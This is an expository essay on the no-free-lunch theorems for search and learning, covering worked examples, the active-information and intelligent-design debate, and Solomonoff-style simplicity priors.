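A method can test the same string twice even if it never tries the same encoding twice. Suppose we add a 21st bit to the hidden-string problem that has no effect on the score. Two of the 2,097,152 encodings now pass. A method that tries them in random order needs 699,051 evaluations on average, while one that always leaves the extra bit at 0 needs 524,288.5, as before. The first method is slower only because it sometimes tests the same 20-bit string with both values of the extra bit.

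Marshall and Hinton prove that, on any set of problems, a randomly chosen method that never repeats an evaluation can be expected to do at least as well as a randomly chosen method that does. Their measures of performance depend only on which different scores a method has obtained. The result does not apply to a method chosen to suit the problem. Under the matching-positions score, a hill climber that flips random bits finds the hidden string in about 60 evaluations, even though it often repeats evaluations.

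They also argue that if a method beats plain enumeration on one set of problems, we should expect it to do worse than enumeration on another set we know nothing about. In this argument, the method is in effect a random choice with respect to the new problems. They acknowledge that people rarely know nothing about how two sets of problems are related.

**Continuous spaces.** Auger and Teytaud studied infinite search spaces in *Continuous Lunches Are Free!* (2007). If the infinitely many candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a weaker form of the theorem holds, in which some probability distributions over functions make all methods equal. For continuous spaces, they proved that no such theorem holds under their definition of a random function. In *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (2009), Rowe, Vose and Wright stated the underlying symmetry in terms of sets instead of probabilities, so that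 it applies to infinite spaces too. Alabert, Berti and colleagues returned to probabilities in *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (2015) and supported Auger and Teytaud's conclusion with fewer assumptions.

The disagreement makes little difference to searches on a computer, where the search space is always finite. Smoothness is what helps in most continuous problems, and rounding preserves it. Nearby settings still have similar scores, so the rounded problems fail the first condition on the checklist.

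A gradient shows how the score would change if each setting moved slightly. Suppose each of the 20 bits becomes a setting between 0 and 1, and the score falls in proportion to each setting's distance from the hidden bit. When every setting is at one half, the sign of each of the gradient's 20 components reveals one hidden bit, so one gradient and one final check are enough to find the string. With pass/fail scoring, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no information about the hidden bits.

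Treating the score and the gradient together as one larger score doesn't bring gradients under the theorem, because a gradient has to agree with nearby scores and most reshuffles would break that agreement.

**Co-evolution.** In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready considered players that train against one another to produce a champion, which then faces an opponent. They found that some training methods are better than others even on average over all possible games.

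For example, suppose a champion can make move A or move B, and the opponent has two possible replies. Each of the four combinations of move and reply is a win or a loss, so there are 16 possible games. The trainer can test two combinations before choosing a move, and succeeds only if the chosen move wins against both replies.

One method tests A against both replies, then chooses A if it won twice and B otherwise. It succeeds in 7 of the 16 games. Another method tests A and B against the first reply only, and chooses a move that won (A if both did). It succeeds in 6. Each possible pair of test results occurs in exactly four games under either method, so the theorem's tie still holds for those results. The success rates differ because success also depends on combinations of move and reply that the methods have not tested.

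Despite this exception, Wolpert and Macready found that the tie still holds in the typical biological case, where species evolve together but no champion emerges.

### Do Sroka's results violate the theorem?

Sroka (2026) tested the theorem in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* by listing every case in a small space. Four candidates, each with a score of 0 or 1, give 16 functions, and each of the 24 search methods tries the candidates in a different fixed order. Sroka counted the evaluations each order needed to find a 0.

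Each of the 24 orders needed 30 evaluations in total across the 16 functions, as expected. The formula (N + 1)/(T + 1) gives 1 evaluation for the function with four 0s, 5 in total for the four functions with three 0s, 10 for the six with two, and 10 for the four with one. Sroka assigned 4 to the remaining function, which has no 0s.

The claimed violations come from new benchmarks that Sroka made by adding and subtracting these functions. Average efficiency, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.33 lower on the new benchmarks, with a p-value of about 4 × 10^−44. But this test compared benchmarks, while the theorem is about whether the methods tie within a benchmark. One closed set can be harder than another for every method. In Sroka's space, functions with a single 0 take 2.5 evaluations on average and functions with three 0s take 1.25, but all 24 orders tie within each group.

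There is also a problem with the new benchmarks, because most of the sums and differences that Sroka lists are identical to the functions they replace. For example, subtracting the scores (0, 1, 0, 0) from (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (1, 0, 0, 0), which was already in the original benchmark under the same number. A search receives only the scores, so it needs the same number of evaluations however the function is written.

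Sroka nevertheless reports four evaluations for the function (1, 0, 1, 1) when it is listed by itself, but three when it is written as the sum of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). A search that tries the first, third, fourth and then second candidate needs four evaluations to find the function's only 0. The same order takes one evaluation on the first part of the sum and two on the second, so the three may come from adding those counts instead of running a new search.

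Sroka describes the new benchmarks as closed in some places and as not closed in others. Neither description implies a violation of the theorem, because the orders must tie on a closed benchmark whose functions are equally likely and may differ on one that is not closed.

Sroka also sampled functions on larger spaces and gave each search four evaluations. At size 30, the best and worst of ten search orders differed by 22 to 30 percentage points over a sample of 50 functions from three classes. This sample is not closed under permutation, so the theorem does not rule out such gaps. The gaps may also be due to chance rather than structure in the functions. If each search succeeded about half the time, chance would typically produce a gap of about 22 points on 50 functions, and nearly 40 points on the 16 or so functions in a single class.

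## Counting the knowledge a successful search must already hold

When the theorem's conditions fail, some methods do better than blind search on average, and how much better depends on how well a method fits the problems it meets. Wolpert and Macready gave this idea of fit a geometric form. Let P(f) be the probability of facing the objective function f. For a method a with a budget of m evaluations,

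chance of success = Σ_f P(success | f, m, a) × P(f).

This is an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists of numbers and adds the results. Wolpert (2012), in *What the No Free Lunch Theorems Really Mean*, points out that the first list describes only the method and the second only the world in which someone uses it.

In the earlier case, exactly one of three candidates passes, and it is equally likely to be A or B but is never C. The search can make two evaluations.

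| Candidate that passes | Probability | A-then-B succeeds | C-then-B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inner product with the probabilities | | 1 | 1/2 |

We can also draw each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per function. The arrow for A-then-B points in the same direction as the arrow for the probabilities, while the arrow for C-then-B is 60 degrees away. If the three functions were equally likely, both arrows would be about 35 degrees from the probability arrow, and both methods would succeed two-thirds of the time. The no-free-lunch theorem means that the arrows for all methods that make no random choices are at the same angle to the arrow for equal probabilities.

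Knowing that the probabilities are unequal isn't enough to favor one search order. Suppose we know that one of the three candidates never passes, but have no idea which. Averaged over the three possibilities, trying A then B succeeds two-thirds of the time, and so does every other order. Wolpert proves more generally that all methods perform equally well when averaged evenly over every possible distribution P(f). To prefer one method, we need some idea of which problems are more likely. People often have such an idea without being able to write it down. Wolpert's example is the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), where years of research have presumably produced methods that suit the routes researchers care about.

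### Measuring the advantage in bits

Let p be blind search's chance of success and q the chance of the method we want to assess, with the same budget. The method's advantage in bits is log2(q/p), so each extra bit doubles the chance of success. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, call this number active information. (William Dembski is a leading proponent of intelligent design, and Robert Marks is an electrical engineer.)

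| What helps the search for the hidden 20-bit string | Budget | Blind search (p) | Method (q) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first ten bits | 1 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| The whole string | 1 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 100% | 20 bits |
| A 1% chance that the string is all zeros | 1,000 | 0.095% | 1.09% | 3.5 bits |
| The matching-positions score | 21 | 0.002% | 100% | 15.6 bits |
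| The matching-positions score | 1,000 | 0.095% | 100% | 10 bits |
| The matching-positions score | 524,288 | 50% | 100% | 1 bit |

The last three rows describe the same hill climber on the same problem. Its advantage shrinks as the budget grows, because blind search catches up, so a figure in bits means little without the budget. No method can gain more than −log2 p bits, since q cannot exceed 1. The advantage can also be negative, as in Dembski and Marks's example of an Easter egg hunt in which someone calls "warmer" as the searcher moves away from the egg.

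The size of an advantage in bits does not show its source. The method in the first row started with ten bits of the answer. The hill climber started with none, because the same short program finds any of the 1,048,576 strings and so cannot contain the target. It needed only the general rule that a correct flip raises the score. The knowledge built into a method can therefore be much smaller than its advantage.

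### Why a large advantage is rare

Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, proves a limit on how many problems can suit one method. A problem in his framework consists of a set of k passing candidates (the target set) and an information resource, which is anything the method can consult, such as a table of scores or a set of training examples. He measures success per evaluation, so p = k/N for a space of N candidates.

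For a fixed method and resource, each candidate receives some average share of the evaluations over a run, and these shares add up to 1. The success rate is the total share that falls on the target set. Each candidate belongs to a fraction k/N of the possible target sets of size k, so the success rate averaged over all those sets is k/N = p, whichever method we chose.

Suppose a fraction r of the target sets give a success rate of at least q. Those sets alone contribute at least r × q to the average, and the others cannot contribute less than zero. So r × q ≤ p, which means

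r ≤ p/q.

This step is Markov's inequality. It holds for every information resource, so the limit also holds over all pairings of targets and resources. An advantage of b bits means that q = 2^b × p, so at most a fraction 2^(−b) of problems can provide it.

When there is a single target, a method can have a success rate of one-half for at most two candidates, because its success rates across all candidates add up to 1. This holds for a space of any size.

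The hill climber finds every one of the 1,048,576 hidden strings, but Montañez counts more problems than these. He treats each pairing of a target with a resource as a separate problem, including pairings in which the scores lead to a string other than the target. A matching-positions score could lead to any of 2^20 strings, and any of 2^20 strings could be the target, which makes 2^40 pairings. The hill climber tests 21 strings on its way to wherever the scores lead, so it hits the target in 21 × 2^20 pairings, exactly as many as blind search does. In the original problem, however, the scores always lead to the target. This is true of only 2^20 pairings, and the hill climber succeeds on all of them.

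Montañez acknowledges that targets and scores are often related, since people commonly define a target as everything that scores above some threshold. The theorem shows that helpful pairings are a small share of all conceivable pairings, but it doesn't show how often they occur in practice.

*Bounding the Number of Favorable Functions in Stochastic Search* (Montañez, 2013) had earlier proved the same limit of 2^(−b) for advantages of two bits or more by counting target sets of every size. When all sizes are counted, a typical target set contains about half of all candidates, so blind search succeeds on about half its tries and no search can improve on it by much more than one bit. The later proof is more useful because it fixes the number of targets and so covers problems with rare solutions.

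### Search without bias

Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019), in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, define a method's bias towards a target as its success rate on that target, averaged over the information resources it might receive, minus blind search's success rate p. They prove that a method with no bias towards a target succeeds at exactly the rate p, which follows directly from the definition.

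Their conservation result is more informative. For any method, the biases towards all targets of a given size add up to zero. Suppose the scores lead to one particular string and the hill climber tests 21 strings on the way. Its success rate is 1/21 when the target is one of those strings and zero when it is any of the other 1,048,555. The 21 large positive biases cancel the roughly one million tiny negative ones.

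"Bias" in this sense includes more than a preference built into the method. If the scores always lead to the target, the hill climber counts as strongly biased towards it, even though its program favours no string over another. The help can come from the scores, so the theorem does not imply that a designer must build the answer into the method.

Montañez's 2016 paper also limits success by the amount of help available. If all target sets of size k are equally likely, then

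q ≤ (I + 1) / (−log2 p),

where I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the resource reveals about the target. With ten bits of information about the hidden string, the limit is 11/20, or 55%. Whether a method can get near this limit depends on how the information arrives. A resource that always reveals the first ten bits allows a success rate of only 1 in 1,024. One that reveals the whole string half of the time, and nothing otherwise, also provides ten bits on average, but allows a rate of just over 50%.

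Montañez applies the bound to a learner that must predict 100 unseen yes/no labels and get at least 90 right. A random guess succeeds with probability of about 2^(−56), or 56 bits. (The paper gives 59 bits, which doesn't agree with its own formula.) For the learner to have an even chance, the training examples must provide at least 27 bits of information about the unseen labels. They can do this only if their labels are related to the unseen ones.

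### Searching for a search

If well-matched methods are rare, one might look for a good method first and then use it to find the target. Dembski and Marks use two theorems to determine whether this saves any effort.

Dembski and Marks's Horizontal No Free Lunch Theorem concerns a search method's average advantage over blind search, measured in bits, across all the targets in a space and weighted by blind search's chance of hitting each one. This average is never above zero, and it is zero only if the method gives every target the same chance as blind search does. Suppose a method chooses A with probability 1/2, and B and C with probability 1/4 each. Blind search chooses each with probability 1/3, so the method gains 0.58 bits if the target is A and loses 0.42 bits if it is B or C, an average loss of 0.08 bits. Dembski and Marks conclude that an arbitrary assumption makes a search worse than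 blind search on average. But the average success rate in this example is still one-third, the same as for blind search. The average in bits is lower only because a logarithm falls more when a probability decreases than it rises when the probability increases by the same amount.

The Vertical No Free Lunch Theorem puts a price on finding a good method. Dembski and Marks represent a method by the probabilities it gives to the N candidates, and choose one such set of probabilities at random, with all of them equally likely. For three candidates, the possible choices form a triangle. Those that give at least probability q to a particular target form a smaller triangle in one corner, with sides 1 − q times as long. If q is one-half, this corner takes up a quarter of the area. With N candidates, the same reasoning in N − 1 dimensions gives

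chance of choosing a good enough method = (1 − q)^(N−1).

For the hidden string, a ten-bit advantage requires q = 1/1,024. The chance of choosing a method that good is about 2^(−1,478), so the search for a search has a difficulty of 1,478 bits, compared with only 20 for guessing the string directly. This difficulty is roughly proportional to q/p, so it grows exponentially with the number of bits gained.

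The information needed to find a good search method depends on how one samples the methods. Suppose we choose among 1,024 methods, each of which fixes the first ten bits to a different setting and guesses the rest. One of them has the ten-bit advantage, and finding it by chance takes ten bits of information instead of 1,478. Dembski and Marks get the larger figure because nearly all of their random methods spread their probability thinly over the million strings. In both cases the average method does no better than blind search, so Markov's inequality sets a minimum of ten bits. That minimum no longer applies if whatever produces the methods tends to produce good ones.

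Dembski and Marks show how knowledge about search methods becomes knowledge about the target. In their example, a searcher looking for a target on a grid of 16 squares has narrowed the choice to two methods. One guesses within the right-hand column and the other within the bottom three rows. If the target is in the bottom right corner, choosing between the methods by coin toss succeeds with probability 1/6, compared with 1/16 for a blind guess, which is a gain of 1.41 bits. If the target is in the bottom left corner, the probability is 1/24, a loss of 0.59 bits. They conclude that a search has no active information unless something introduces it, either in the search itself or at some higher level.

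### From the theorems to a designer

Dembski and Marks note that in computer searches, this information typically comes from programmers who know something about the problem. Dembski draws a similar conclusion about nature, and Felsenstein (2009), in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID ... or something else*, quotes his view that the analysis points to "information sources beyond evolution and thus, indirectly, to a designer". Besides theorems, the argument includes claims that no theorem supports.

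| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Any one method has a large advantage on only a small share of all pairings of targets and resources | Theorem |
| If the average method does no better than blind search, good methods are rare | Theorem |
| The match between evolution and its environment is like a random draw from all possible matches | Assumption |
| The information must therefore come from outside nature | Interpretation |
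| The outside source is an intelligent designer | Interpretation |

In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005), the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the assumption in the third row. He is responding to Dembski's earlier book *No Free Lunch*, and he accepts its starting point, that blind search could not have produced large animals. There are around 10^1,800,000,000 DNA sequences up to the length of the human genome, and only a minute fraction would produce any creature. But he denies that the no-free-lunch theorem shows that natural selection could not have produced large animals either.

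If every possible fitness function is equally likely, each sequence's fitness is independent of the fitness of all the others. English had proved that all search methods perform equally well in this case. Under this assumption, changing a single letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as harmful as replacing the whole genome with a random one. Häggström remarks that, given the human mutation rate, we would all be dead. In reality, most single-letter changes have no detectable effect on fitness. Similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which gives a local search a chance of succeeding.

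Häggström argues that including clustered functions does not make the uniform average fair, because the average gives them almost no weight. He imagines measuring 1,000 widely separated pairs of neighbouring sequences and finding that fitness is nearly equal within each pair but differs greatly between pairs. Any scientist would take this as strong evidence of clustering, but someone who began with the uniform distribution would still expect complete disorder everywhere else, because under that distribution no measurement gives information about any other. *How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?* compares starting from the uniform distribution to assuming that all possible images are equally likely, which makes it almost certain that any given picture is plain grey.

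Dembski's second defence is that if fitness is not disordered in this way, a designer must have arranged it. Häggström sees no reason to expect natural processes to produce a uniform distribution. We would expect clustering wherever similar causes have similar effects, and biochemistry can explain particular cases. For example, many mutations do nothing because they fall in stretches of DNA that code for nothing. He adds that clustering doesn't guarantee that evolution can reach high fitness, but showing that it can't requires studying realistic fitness functions.

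Dembski and Marks justify equal probabilities by Bernoulli's Principle of Insufficient Reason, which says we must treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no information about them. The principle doesn't specify which possibilities to treat equally. Weighting the 1,024 methods above equally put the required information at ten bits, while weighting all sets of probabilities equally put it at 1,478. We also have information about nature. *Another smackdown of Dembski & Marks* (The Panda's Thumb, 2009) reports that a blogger called the Metropolis Sampler objected that scientists judge a model by how well it describes and predicts, not by its distance from a uniform distribution. Wolpert himself writes that the no-free-lunch theorems in no sense advocate a uniform distribution.

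Wolpert also reviewed Dembski's book, and the text is in FRDB Archives, an archive of forum posts. He calls Dembski's arguments "fatally informal and imprecise", and objects that the theorems don't cover species that evolve together. The second objection is weaker, since Häggström thinks a no-free-lunch theorem for such species would be easy to prove, and Wolpert and Macready later found that the tie does hold in the typical biological case. Such a theorem would still depend on a uniform distribution, so Häggström's objection applies to it too.

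One can also ask why nature has regularities at all. We can't conclude from either of Dembski and Marks's theorems that a regular world is improbable without first assigning probabilities to possible worlds, and assigning equal probabilities would repeat the disputed assumption at a higher level.

Their accounting is more useful for judging experiments. Montañez warns researchers who study genetic algorithms (search methods modelled on natural selection) not to credit the algorithm with information that comes from choosing a target to suit it. That choice can contribute up to log2 N bits, which is all 20 bits for the hidden string. The matching-positions score raises a similar concern, because whoever computes it must already know the string. Many other scores can be computed without knowing the answer. For example, a person can count how many logical clauses a setting of 100 variables satisfies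 without knowing any setting that satisfies them all. In the experiment where citrate was the only carbon source, the researchers chose the food without needing to know which mutations would let a cell use it.

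## Deciding what may be assumed about the problems that occur

Predicting which problems are likely from the ones that have come up so far is itself a learning task, so a no-free-lunch theorem applies to it too. Experience alone therefore can't justify expecting new problems to resemble old ones.

### The theorem for learning

Wolpert published the learning theorem in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). The theorem considers errors only on inputs outside the training examples, because a learner can get the training examples right by memorising them. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version that needs only counting. Suppose a function assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen the correct outputs for m of them. Then k^(n−m) functions fit these examples.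 For any unseen input and any of the k outputs, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions assign that output to that input.

In their example, the inputs and outputs are both the numbers from 0 to 18. The learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. There are 19^16, or about 288 quintillion, functions that fit these observations. Of these, 19^15 send 0 to 0, another 19^15 send 0 to 1, and so on for all 19 possible answers. If every function is equally likely, the observations give no reason to guess 0 over any other number.

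Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state the result as an error rate. Averaged over all functions, every learner gets a fraction (k−1)/k of the unseen inputs wrong, which is 18/19 in this example and one-half for yes/no questions. They think this average is a poor guide to the real world. After a thousand years of blue skies, someone who gave all possibilities equal weight would have to say that the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

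Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit all three observations, if results wrap round to 0 after 18. Most people would guess the first. The two functions disagree on all 16 unseen inputs; for example, the second sends 0 to 9.

Belonging to a small family does not favor f(x) = x over the second function. The function f(x) = x is one of 361 straight lines. Three random outputs would fit some line only one time in 19, so a fit to a line is some evidence of a real pattern. A fit to a cubic is no such evidence, because some cubic fits any three outputs. But the second function also belongs to a family of 361, made up of x³ − 4x² plus any straight line. In both families, the first two observations leave only one function, which correctly predicts the third observation.

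Ebtekar and colleagues built the second family after seeing the data, so the usual guarantees of learning theory don't apply to it. But someone who happened to choose it beforehand would have had the same guarantees as someone who chose the straight lines. A small family protects against overfitting, in which a function fits the training examples well but fails on new ones. However, the family may not contain a good function. To choose between equally small families, a learner needs an inductive bias, something that makes it prefer one answer over others that fit the data equally well.

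### Learning from past problems

Experience with other problems does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a learner already knows several functions from 19 numbers to 19 numbers completely. There are 19^19, or about 2 × 10^24, such functions. If every sequence of functions is equally likely, each function is equally likely to come next, whatever came before. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by treating the sequence as one large function that assigns a problem to each position. Each past problem is then a single observation of this larger function, so the same counting argument applies.

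Wolpert makes a similar point with two scientists who choose from the same list of learning algorithms. One uses whichever algorithm did best on data held back from training, and the other uses whichever did worst. Each scientist's way of choosing is itself a learning algorithm, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the first scientist's predictions.

Ebtekar and colleagues also apply the argument to natural selection, using an infinite population of creatures without mutation. Each creature computes a fixed function that maps each of 19 numbers to one of the same 19. Each day the environment presents one number, and only the creatures that return that number survive. If the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if all functions were equally common at the start, selection does not make the survivors any better at new numbers. Only one in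 19 will survive a new number on the fourth day, the same proportion as on the first.

A slightly uneven starting population is enough to change this. Suppose one creature in a million computes f(x) = x and the others are spread evenly over all functions. Each new number removes about 18 in 19 of the others but none of the creatures that compute f(x) = x. After five days, those creatures make up 71% of the survivors, and 73% of the population passes the sixth test instead of 5%. The average in the theorem still holds, because the environment could equally have rewarded f(x) = x for five days and any of 18 other answers on the sixth. In each of those 18 cases, only 1.5% would survive.

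A learner therefore needs some initial bias, but a very small one can be enough if it favours the right function. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that nature supplies such a bias. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that simple circuits can compute would turn up more often, perhaps even before life began. Evidence could support or undermine this claim about chemistry, but the theorem can neither prove nor refute it.

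### Giving short programs more weight

The best-developed proposal for a general starting bias is based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The proposal measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about a million bits long.

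There are few short programs, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. An average over all functions is therefore almost entirely an average over functions with no pattern for a learner to find.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a different prior, meaning a probability distribution over possible problems that is fixed before seeing any data. If we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit and then run it, Solomonoff's prior probability for a sequence of data is the chance that the program's output begins with that sequence. The chance of writing a particular 100-bit program is 2^(−100), and each extra bit halves it. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, argue that this prior is the natural choice if we assume that some unknown program produced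 the problem.

Solomonoff's predictor uses this prior to give a probability to each next bit. In effect, it combines the predictions of all programs, weighted by their prior probability and by how well they have predicted so far. To compare it with another predictor, we can define each predictor's loss as −log2 of the probability it gave to the bit that came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, one bit if it was one-half, and two bits if it was one-quarter.

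Let w be the prior weight of the rival's program. The combined predictor gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the rival gives it, because the rival is one of the programs in the combination. Taking logarithms,

loss of the combined predictor − loss of the rival ≤ log2(1/w).

For a rival predictor with a 100-bit program, this difference is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence. If the rival always gives the correct bit a probability of one, the combined predictor can give it a probability of one-half or less at most 100 times. By contrast, a predictor that starts with equal probabilities for all sequences loses one bit at every step, even on an endless string of ones.

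This guarantee holds against every computable predictor, meaning any that a program can carry out. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, distinguishes two ways to use it. One is to assume that a computable process produces the data, and then the predictor's probabilities converge on the true ones. He doubts we can know that the world works this way, and cites a statistician's joke that nature is not bound by the limits on what statisticians can compute. The other is to assume only that our own methods are computable, and to aim to do about as well as the best of them.

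Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable predictor could do the same job. Given any computable predictor, one can work out its probabilities for the next bit and choose a bit to which it gives a probability of one-half or less. Repeating this produces a sequence that the predictor never learns. The sequence is computable, because the procedure that builds it only has to run the predictor, so some other program predicts it perfectly.

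People can compute approximations to Solomonoff's predictor that eventually settle on its probabilities. But Sterkenburg points out that no one can tell how close an approximation is, and a later one may be worse than an earlier one. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs side by side and gives each program of n bits a share 2^(−n) of the computing time, so a 100-bit program would get less than one part in 10^30. Levin's search, a method for solving problems, divides its time in a similar way. The approximation competes well with rivals whose programs are short and fast, but the extra running time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the rival's program. A guarantee about how much data a learner needs can therefore be useless to someone with limited computing power.

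### How much the simplicity prior helps

The learning theorem does not apply under Solomonoff's prior, because that prior does not weight all functions equally. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains that a learner biased toward simple functions can beat chance on simple targets, even though it performs exactly at chance when averaged over all targets. This does not establish how large the benefit is under Solomonoff's prior.

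Lattimore and Hutter prove that a learner can do better than chance on yes/no questions, but they call the result "extremely weak", and the proof uses very little of the available structure. The inputs are all strings of n bits, and the learner sees the labels of all but a fixed number of them. If every label it has seen is 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. The function that always gives 1 has a fixed share of the prior's weight however large n is, so this rule gains a little on average. On the remaining functions, the learner can always choose answers that do no worse than chance.

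They then study a learner that always picks the simplest function that fits its training data, and find that its success depends on which examples it sees. Suppose the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits and the label is the first bit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that start with 0, every label it sees is 0, so the simplest fit is probably "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight.

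If someone instead chose the training strings by tossing a coin for each one, there would be a 1 in 256 chance that none of them started with 1. Given some strings that start with 1 and some that don't, the learner would very likely find the right rule. Lattimore and Hutter believe that even the best learner is unlikely to do well without good training data. Part of the success that people might credit to the simplicity prior therefore comes from the choice of data.

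The gain for search is even smaller. Everitt and colleagues prove that some methods beat others under their version of Solomonoff's prior, but no computable method can do much better than random search on average.

The hidden string with pass/fail scoring helps explain this. Its full table of scores has over a million entries, but a short program can produce the table given the 20-bit target, so the function is simple by this measure. That simplicity helps a learner, which can answer "fail" every time and be right for every string except the target, but it doesn't help a searcher, which has to find the target. A learner predicting a sequence also sees the next bit whatever it predicted, while a searcher sees only the scores of the candidates it tries.

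In a space of N candidates, describing the position of a single target takes about log2 N bits, so each pass/fail function with one target gets a prior weight of about 1/N times a constant. There are N such functions, so their combined share of the prior's weight stays fixed however large the space becomes. If that share were one in a million, these functions alone would add about 576 billion evaluations to the average of any search method for 60-bit programs, and each extra bit would double that figure. This partly answers Culberson's question about an adversary with little memory, since an adversary that stores only the target can still make search take exponential time on average.

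For any computable search method, a short program can also construct a problem that is hard for that method in particular. The program simulates the method, finds which candidate it would try last if all the others failed, and makes that candidate the target.

But a few very hard problems can make this average high even when search usually succeeds quickly. If one problem in a million takes 10^17 evaluations or more and all the others take a thousand, the average is at least 10^11, but a search limited to a thousand evaluations succeeds almost every time. The result of Everitt and colleagues shows that no general method has a low average number of evaluations under this prior. Neither that result nor simplicity alone is enough to tell whether search usually succeeds on the problems people meet.

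### Taking account of the information already at hand

The older guarantee is weak when the competing predictor has a long program. A trained language model may take billions of bits to write out, so a bound based on program length would allow it to outperform Solomonoff's predictor by billions of bits. Ebtekar and colleagues deal with this by giving the universal predictor access to all the information its user already has, which they call the user's information vantage point.

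They illustrate the idea with different ways to specify the text of *Hamlet*. Someone with no resources would need the whole play. Someone with decompression software could use a smaller file, someone with internet access could use a short download command, and someone who had memorised the play would need only its title. Similarly, a language model that anyone can download has a short description for a user with an internet connection, while next year's stock prices have no short description for that user.

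Let q be the information at hand, p the rival's program and x the data to predict. Write K(x | q) for −log2 of the probability that the universal predictor gives to x when it can read q. The rival's information about the data is

I = K(x | q) − K(x | p, q),

the number of bits that the universal predictor would save if it could read the rival's program as well. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that

loss of the universal predictor − loss of the rival ≤ I + a constant.

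The proof first shows that a universal predictor that could read the rival's program would do at least as well as the rival, up to a constant. It then shows that any further advantage the rival has over the predictor that reads only q must come from what p adds.

A rival can therefore win by about 1,000 bits if it contains 1,000 unpredictable bits of the future data, but it gains nothing from containing a million random bits unrelated to the data. If the data is the hidden string, a rival that already contains that string can win by at most about 20 bits.

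A second theorem concerns where such a rival could come from. Suppose a design procedure produces p from q, coin tosses and new code. On average, the information in p about x is at most the length of the new code plus a constant. By Markov's inequality, the chance of exceeding this limit by b bits is at most 2^(−b), the same bound as in Montañez's theorem about favourable problems.

Dembski and Marks make a similar claim, that a search has no advantage unless something puts information into it, but they measure advantage over blind search. Ebtekar and colleagues measure it over a universal predictor, which already exploits every pattern a short program can describe. This predictor can beat blind guessing on patterned data without special information about those data, because it can find the pattern as it goes.

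The bound assumes that the universal predictor has unlimited computing time, and it guarantees only that no accessible rival is much better, not that the predictions are accurate. It also applies only to losses based on probabilities, not to the number of wrong guesses. If a predictor must answer 0 or 1, an adversary can make it wrong every time by choosing the opposite, even though one of the strategies "always 0" and "always 1" would have been right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that we should not expect to meet such a sequence in nature, but they leave a bound for other losses to future work.

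### Objections to Occam's razor as a foundation

The most familiar objection is that simplicity depends on the programming language. Suppose a language has a one-letter command for x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 and no direct way to write f(x) = x. In that language the cubic is simpler, and a learner that prefers short programs would predict that 0 maps to 9.

The standard reply is that any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translation program. The complexities measured on any two computers therefore differ by at most a fixed amount, which matters less as the data grow. Sterkenburg answers that if we fix the data first, we can then choose a computer that makes the difference as large as we like. Lattimore and Hutter accept that their example with 16 strings is small enough for this to matter, but they expect the problem to disappear for natural computers once there are more than about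 1,000 inputs, a reply that depends heavily on which computers count as natural.

Ebtekar and colleagues do not look for an absolute measure of simplicity. They count every language the user knows as part of the information at hand, so switching to a better one takes only a short pointer. We could easily specify f(x) = x before we saw any of the three observations, but we could not easily single out the cubic until we had seen all three. That seems a better reason for preferring f(x) = x than calling it simple. But it is a fact about us, and it gives no assurance that further observations will fit f(x) = x.

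Another answer is that real data happen to be simple, so methods that favour simplicity work. Goldblum and colleagues make this argument in a 2024 paper, attributing the broad success of machine learning to low-complexity structure that datasets and models share. Ebtekar and colleagues object to it. The claim may well be true of past successes, but using it to justify expecting more of them requires assuming that future problems will resemble past ones, which is the assumption in dispute. The claim can therefore help explain why a method worked, but it does not answer the learning theorem without an assumption.

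Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains Solomonoff's guarantee. The proof above needs only that every rival gets some positive weight w. We could give the largest weights to any thousand complicated programs, and the predictor would still learn every computable pattern in the end. The weights must eventually become small, because infinitely many positive weights could not otherwise add up to 1, but any finite set of programs can still be ranked in any order. When data is limited, that order can determine what the learner predicts.

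Sterkenburg is equally sceptical of calling Solomonoff's predictor a gold standard that practical methods should approximate. For any working method, we can design a universal computer for which that method counts as an approximation of the predictor. Every such approximation is computable, so by Putnam's argument it cannot learn all computable patterns, which is the ability that made the standard attractive. He thinks it more useful to ask what bias a given method has and which data suit it.

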